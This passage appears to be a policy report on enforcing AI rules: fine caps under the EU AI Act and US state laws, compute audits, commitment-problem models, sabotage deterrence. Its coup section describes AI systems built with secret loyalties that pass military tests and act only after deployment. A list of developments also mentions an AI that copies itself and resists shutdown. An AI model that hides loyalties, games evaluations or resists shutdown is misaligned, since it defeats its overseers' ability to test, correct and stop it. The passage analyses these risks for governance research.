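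A sentence that passed all four tests would be easy to write. It might say that each company will give an auditor chosen by the Commerce Department access to its computing records within 30 days, and pay $10 million for every day it refuses. The companies probably would not have signed that. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI compute, signed nothing. The Accord could still matter if the promised meetings produce a written standard, which a court might later use to judge whether a company had been careless.

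### What binding law requires

The European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documentation since August 2025. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this group. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers, and it can order them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

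California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This makes a company's own policy legally binding, but the company still writes the policy and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and protects employees who report dangers. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 but shortens the reporting period to 72 hours, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315.

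The duties in the European, Californian and New York laws mainly raise the chance of detection, p, rather than forbid dangerous practices. None of them caps the compute a developer may use.

Congress has not passed an equivalent. The proposed FRONTIER Act would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues). Companies now disclose most information about automated AI research voluntarily or not at all. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill that month to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors and to override only state laws that are less strict. Democrats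 won both houses in November, which improves the prospects for regulation, but Trahan's Republican co-author had not agreed to her changes.

### What the largest European fine would have to outweigh

The AI Act caps a fine on a provider of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. Using the preceding year's revenue makes the cap much lower for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Its revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so the largest possible fine in 2026 is $138 million.

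A fine in 2027 would depend on revenue in 2026. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* gives Anthropic's revenue as $33.24 billion for the first nine months, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about $50.2 billion and the maximum fine about $1.5 billion. The table compares the penalties with Anthropic's third-quarter sales.

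| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, fine in 2026 | $138 million | 18 hours |
| EU AI Act, fine in 2027 | $1.5 billion | 8 days |
| California's SB 53, per violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |

A developer that breaks the law gains what it would have lost by complying, not a whole year's revenue. Complying might, for instance, mean delaying a model until it has finished a required evaluation. Suppose the delay lasts two months and costs Anthropic 10% of its sales during that time. At the third quarter's rate, that is about $1.1 billion, and most of it is lost profit because much of the computing bill stays the same either way. Even if the Commission imposed the maximum fine of $1.5 billion, the fine would outweigh the gain only if the chance of having to pay it were at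 least 75%.

If the delay also let a competitor take the lead, the gain from skipping the evaluation could be many times larger. An order to withdraw the model from Europe would then deter the company more than the fine, provided European customers bring in enough of its revenue. As of December 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, so there is no record yet of how it will use that power.

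### Auditing how companies use their compute

Rules on training would be easier to enforce if outsiders knew what companies did with their chips. Lifland and colleagues tentatively suggest that the US government could slow AI development by requiring companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to other purposes. One version would reserve 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes, leaving 5% for everything else, including secret work on more capable models. Companies could still earn money from their chips, so they would gain less by breaking this rule than by breaking a complete shutdown.

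Dean and Larsen (2026), two of the same group, propose a way to check such shares in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would log every job on its chips, recording the type of chip, the hours and the person or account responsible. It would convert the hours into a common unit and use both software and human reviewers to sort the jobs by purpose. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as not advancing capabilities. An outside auditor would then check the report.

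In their illustration, a company with no limit spends 66% of its compute on making models more capable. Under a limit, that share falls to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. They recommend including the report in the framework that SB 53 requires and later moving it into financial disclosures, where a false statement carries heavier liability. Executives who could be personally liable would have good reason to check the figures before signing. Anthropic now publishes such disclosures as a listed company, while OpenAI does not yet.

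Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown against a company that wants to cheat. They argue that additional measures could hold the error to about 6%, though this estimate comes from reasoning about the method rather than from a trial at a company. If it means 6% of all the company's compute, an auditor could easily tell whether a company had cut capabilities research from 66% to 20%. But the error would exceed the entire 5% that Lifland and colleagues' rule leaves for other work.

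A ban on individual training runs would need a far more precise audit. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 puts 6% of it at about 71,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues' figures imply that this many chips could finish, in about four hours, a run that their draft treaty would ban.

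## Whether anyone could still punish a holder that pulls ahead

Fines, sanctions and court orders deter a holder only while it needs something the punishers control. A holder whose AI improves much faster than everyone else's may need less from the punishers each year, and others who expect this will trust its promises less today. Political scientists have studied the same problem between rival states, and economists between companies and their host governments.

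### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

War is wasteful, so two states that agree on who would probably win should both prefer to settle on terms that reflect the likely result. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives two reasons why they may fight anyway. States have secrets about their strength and a motive to bluff. They may also face a commitment problem, in which one cannot convince the other that it will keep the settlement.

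Suppose A is overtaking B. B would accept a deal if A promised to demand no more in ten years than it does now, and A would gladly promise that. But no court could hold A to its word, and in ten years A will be strong enough to get more. B can predict this, so it may attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

Let p₁ be A's chance of winning a war this year and p₂ its chance in every later year. B's cost of fighting is c, measured in years of everything at stake, and δ is the value B puts on next year relative to this one. Fearon shows that B will attack now if

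δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

If δ is 0.9, c is 2 and A would have a 50% chance of winning a war now, B tolerates an expected rise in that chance to 55% but attacks if it expects a rise to 60%. B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not think that A is malicious or will ever attack. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans, and nobody could have enforced a Russian promise to hold back. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war but doubts that it caused the war by itself.

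*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to a race for superintelligence, and claims that the commitment problem adds to a significant risk of war before any state builds it. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, introduces work by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that A has reason not to arm if B can see it arming and can credibly threaten to attack. In their account, the danger is greatest when B can't see clearly and has to act on suspicion, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. A hidden training run would put rivals in that position.

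A rising state can sometimes protect itself by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon points to European powers that gained territory and let their rivals make compensating gains. A country ahead in AI could give others chips or access to its models, which would reassure them more than a promise to share later.

### How large a shift breaks a bargain

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds one condition behind several kinds of conflict. Two parties divide a stream of benefits with a total value of B. Either can use force to secure a share for itself, but force destroys some of the benefits. M₁ is what the rising party could secure in this way and M₂ is what the other could secure. Whatever is left of B after subtracting both is the surplus that agreement preserves. Bargaining breaks down if

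δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left-hand side is the coming shift in power and the right-hand side is the surplus. For illustration, suppose the benefits are worth 100 and either country could secure 40 by fighting now, so the surplus is 20. If the leader will be able to secure 50 next year, valued from today, the follower can still expect up to 50 by waiting, so it keeps the peace. If the leader will be able to secure 70, it can credibly leave the follower at most 30, so the follower fights for its 40 now, although both would have done better with a permanent split of 50 each.

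Concessions can shift the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use his stronger position to demand more. A government that lets a rival buy advanced chips takes a similar risk. But in another of Fearon's models, the parties never fight if each concession changes the military balance only slightly. Powell shows that a sudden jump in one side's chance of winning can lead to war, but if fighting destroys 20% of the benefits, the jump has to be about 25 percentage points to make war certain. Steady progress in AI would therefore give rivals time to renegotiate, while one large breakthrough might not.

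In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu makes a related argument about rulers. Citizens can't rely on a deal that pays a dictator to give up harmful policies, because nobody can enforce it. The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will reach an efficient arrangement, whoever starts with the legal rights. For example, a factory that pollutes a river will stop if the fishermen downstream lose more than the factory gains, because they can pay it to stop. But a dictator who keeps his power can take the citizens' money and carry on as before, and if he gives up his power, the citizens can stop paying.

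A laboratory experiment reported in *The Political Coase Theorem* supports this. Groups reached better outcomes when players had more ways to commit themselves, even if only some players had them. But participants in an experiment can rely on the experimenter to enforce a commitment, while a government negotiating with a dominant AI company would have no such enforcer.

### When the government gains the upper hand

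In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the American economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain", in which the owner of the resource becomes weaker after the deal. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* that a government offers a mining company generous terms because the company can choose among several countries. Once the company has invested in a mine, it cannot move the mine elsewhere. The government can then raise taxes or seize the mine, especially if local firms have learned to run it.

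A hypothetical data centre costs $10 billion to build, earns $4 billion a year and costs $1 billion a year to run. To attract it, a government promises to tax it at $0.3 billion a year. Once it is built, the government can demand almost $3 billion a year, and the company will still do better by paying than by closing.

Chile nationalised the American copper companies Kennecott and Anaconda in 1971. Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside the country and got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had no allies in Chile and got nothing. According to Eden and colleagues, bargains with manufacturers seldom became obsolete, particularly in high technology, because governments wanted the companies' next products. Foreign carmakers in Mexico grew stronger after they arrived because local suppliers came to depend on them. Sauvant and Wells add in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain*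 (2021) that investment treaties now protect foreign investors from unwanted renegotiation.

An AI company has both kinds of asset. Its data centres are as immobile as a mine, but the host government also wants the next model and needs the company's staff to build it. The government's bargaining power therefore grows as the company builds more data centres and shrinks as the company's lead grows. If the lead became large enough, the company, rather than the government, could rewrite the terms.

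### When compliance stops paying

The compliance condition, p × L ≥ G, applies to a single moment. The example below models a growing lead by raising the gain from breach (G) and lowering the loss from punishment (L) each quarter. The amounts are invented and in billions of dollars, and the chance of detection (p) stays at one half.

| Quarter | Gain from breach | Loss if punished in that quarter | Expected loss, caught at once | Expected loss, caught two quarters later |
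|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 24 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

If inspectors catch a breach immediately, the holder complies for a year and stops in quarter 5, when the expected loss from a breach (4) is less than the gain (6.5). If they take two quarters to find it, the punishment will have weakened by then, so the holder stops complying in quarter 3. The chance of detection is the same in both cases, so the delay alone shortens compliance by six months.

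Better inspection helps only for a while. Raising p to 0.82 would keep the holder compliant in quarter 5, but in quarter 6 the gain is 7.5 and the loss is only 4, so even certain detection would not be enough. If the holder had instead deposited $6 billion with outsiders at the start, to be forfeited after a breach, its loss in quarter 5 would be 14 and its expected loss 7, slightly more than the gain. The deposit would keep the holder compliant for one more quarter, but only if the holder couldn't recover the money by force.

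Rivals can make the same calculation, and if they expect a breach in quarter 5, they have a reason to use their power in quarter 4, before the holder has broken any rule. The lead in the table grows at the same rate whether or not the holder cheats. A secret training run would probably make the lead grow faster, so L would fall faster than the table shows.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

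At home, L depends heavily on officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this check, even in an established democracy. They describe three routes. A head of state or general could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalty to themselves into systems that would pass the army's tests and act on that loyalty only after the army had deployed them. A few people could keep exclusive access to AI that was better than any human at hacking, planning and designing weapons, and use it to gain power until nobody could stop them.

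A calculation shows why the first route matters. Suppose an unlawful seizure of power needs 20 units to obey, and each has a 90% chance of obeying, independently of the others. The seizure has about a 12% chance of succeeding. If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of the units, the chance rises to about 59%. Real units watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and a few early refusals could set off many more. Replacing most of the units with AI would also remove most of the people who could start such a chain of refusals.

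Davidson and his colleagues want developers to adopt rules against helping anyone, including their own leaders, seize power. They also want developers to audit models for secret loyalties and share their most powerful systems with several parties. They think governments should set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

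Sharing access is probably the most useful of these measures because it does not rely on the honesty of the person it restrains. An audit has to find something that a skilled developer has hidden. Buying from several suppliers makes a secret loyalty in any one model less dangerous, but it could also help a ruler replace a supplier that refuses to obey. When Anthropic refused two uses of its models in 2026, the Department of War could turn to other vendors. Having several suppliers protects the public only if each controls something essential, so that one refusal is enough to stop an unlawful order.

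### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Governments might also lose the means to limit AI even if no one seizes power. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen developments that would make it harder to stop or slow AI later. Barnett judges them against the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, his fellow researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause mass harm, help build a model that could, or be modified into either kind.

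| Development | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| They lose track of existing chips, through smuggling, stockpiling or secret military sites | With difficulty |
| Chip production spreads to more factories and countries | With difficulty |
| Holders learn to fool the monitoring of chips | Yes |
| Developers can train across many small, unmonitored sites | With difficulty |
| Better algorithms reduce the compute needed | Almost impossible |
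| New methods, or running a model for longer, make large training runs less important | Almost impossible |
| Restrictions on research fail | With difficulty |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| The weights of such a model are published or stolen | Almost impossible |
| Someone releases an AI that can copy itself and resist shutdown | Almost impossible |
| Society comes to depend on AI, or voters want more of it | With difficulty |
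| AI companies gain political influence | Yes |
| States refuse international inspection | Yes |
| Leaders are unwilling to punish violators | Yes |
| More countries become AI powers, alliances loosen, or the United States and China go to war | With difficulty |

These developments reinforce one another. Untracked chips matter more once developers can link small sites, and a model that can do AI research makes it much less useful to restrict human researchers. Better algorithms also limit how long any compute cap can work. Barnett cites estimates that they reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would therefore fit under the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ in a little over four years at the lower rate, or just over one year at the higher rate.

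Barnett would restrict training rather than use because a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch even small groups of chips. If the model could also spread by itself, they might have to consider shutting down the internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, though some data centres are shielded against those.

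The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and his institute already favours a ban. He also concedes that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and that nobody knows what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. He concludes that governments should prepare early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing monitoring technology, requiring developers to report what their models can do, and talking to rivals. These steps would also be useful for much milder rules, so governments have reason to take them even if they reject a ban.

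One of his recommendations is to limit small buyers' purchases of chips and have them rent computing over the internet instead, which keeps the hardware in a few large data centres where inspectors can find it. He does not weigh the drawback that this also puts more compute in the hands of a few holders, which is the kind of concentration Davidson and his colleagues worry about. The measure helps governments restrain companies, but it also makes it easier for one government or company to control everybody's access.

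### How far ahead the leaders are

On the evidence from 2026, no holder has yet pulled far ahead. Open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so anyone with enough chips can run something close to the leader's model. The leading developers also have fairly similar amounts of compute. By Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.46 times as much as Anthropic, a lead equal to about three months of growth at OpenAI's recent pace of quadrupling each year. Its lead over SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers, was equal to about nine months of growth.

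China is further behind in hardware. Even if Huawei's Horinger site quadrupled its capacity each year, it would take nearly two years to reach Colossus 2's current capacity. This comparison covers only two sites, and Chinese developers can also use chips elsewhere, including smuggled ones.

Measuring a lead in months can understate it if AI speeds up AI research. If the leader's own systems made its research five times as fast, it would make twenty months of progress at today's pace in four months, and a follower without those systems would fall further behind every week. Barnett treats the companies' race to automate their research as one of the main signs that governments are running out of time. Publication and theft help followers catch up, since copying a method is much faster than inventing one.

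### What a leader still needs from others

A leader also needs a steady supply of new chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print their finest patterns. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature, so no country could replace these suppliers quickly.

A supplier that stopped deliveries would slow the leader but not disable it, because the chips already installed would keep working. But a rival that had half the leader's compute and kept quadrupling its own each year would catch up in six months. That is a large penalty for a company and potentially for a state. It is unclear, though, whether anyone would impose it on the United States. Taiwan depends on American support for its defence, and the Netherlands is an American ally. China would have the strongest motive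 but controls neither supplier.

Electricity gives outsiders less leverage over a state. A data centre that draws a gigawatt needs a power station, fuel and usually the local grid. Its own government can cut these off, which makes electricity a useful check on companies, but a foreign government can't do so without an attack.

Staff can restrain both, and OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 how much pressure they can apply by threatening to leave together. But automated research would weaken this check as well as widen the lead. Chips would then be the most durable of the three dependencies, because building factories takes much longer than improving software.

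### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival were close to dominating the world through it. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The sabotage might begin with spying and secret cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then escalate to attacks on power stations or, in the extreme case, bombing the data centre. If every leading state expects this, none gains by racing ahead. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes relations between the great powers. To make it more stable, they want states to agree on how such attacks would escalate and to build large data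 centres away from cities.

Unlike a fine, sabotage lowers G in the compliance condition, because a successful attack denies the holder the model it broke the rule to build. An attack with a 60% chance of ruining a run worth $10 billion cuts the run's expected value to $4 billion, even if the holder suffers no other loss. This makes sabotage one of the few responses that could restrain a state rich enough to ignore sanctions.

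Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an obvious attack, whereas under the AI version a state would have to strike first, based on its own intelligence about a project that has not yet hurt anyone. David Abecassis, who helped write the draft treaty, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal would need changes to meet the usual conditions for deterrence. Rivals would have to know which activities provoke an attack and be able to detect them in time.

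Powell's condition also suggests that when sabotage destroys little, a small shift in power is enough to make a follower attack, because an agreement would preserve only a small surplus. A threat intended to keep the peace could therefore lead to frequent attacks on data centres. States might accept some of these attacks, as they already accept spying, but each one could be mistaken for the start of a war.

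Leaders may be unwilling to risk punishing a violator. Barnett replies that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to act. That seems plausible for a state that believes AI threatens everyone, but less so for one that mainly fears losing the AI race, because it could put the same effort into catching up.

Sabotage also has to come early. Once the holder has finished training a model, it can store copies of the weights in many places, and destroying the data centre will not destroy the model. A state that is well ahead may also have better AI for defending its networks and striking back. The follower's threat of sabotage is therefore most credible at the beginning, when the follower has the least evidence that the leader is doing anything wrong.
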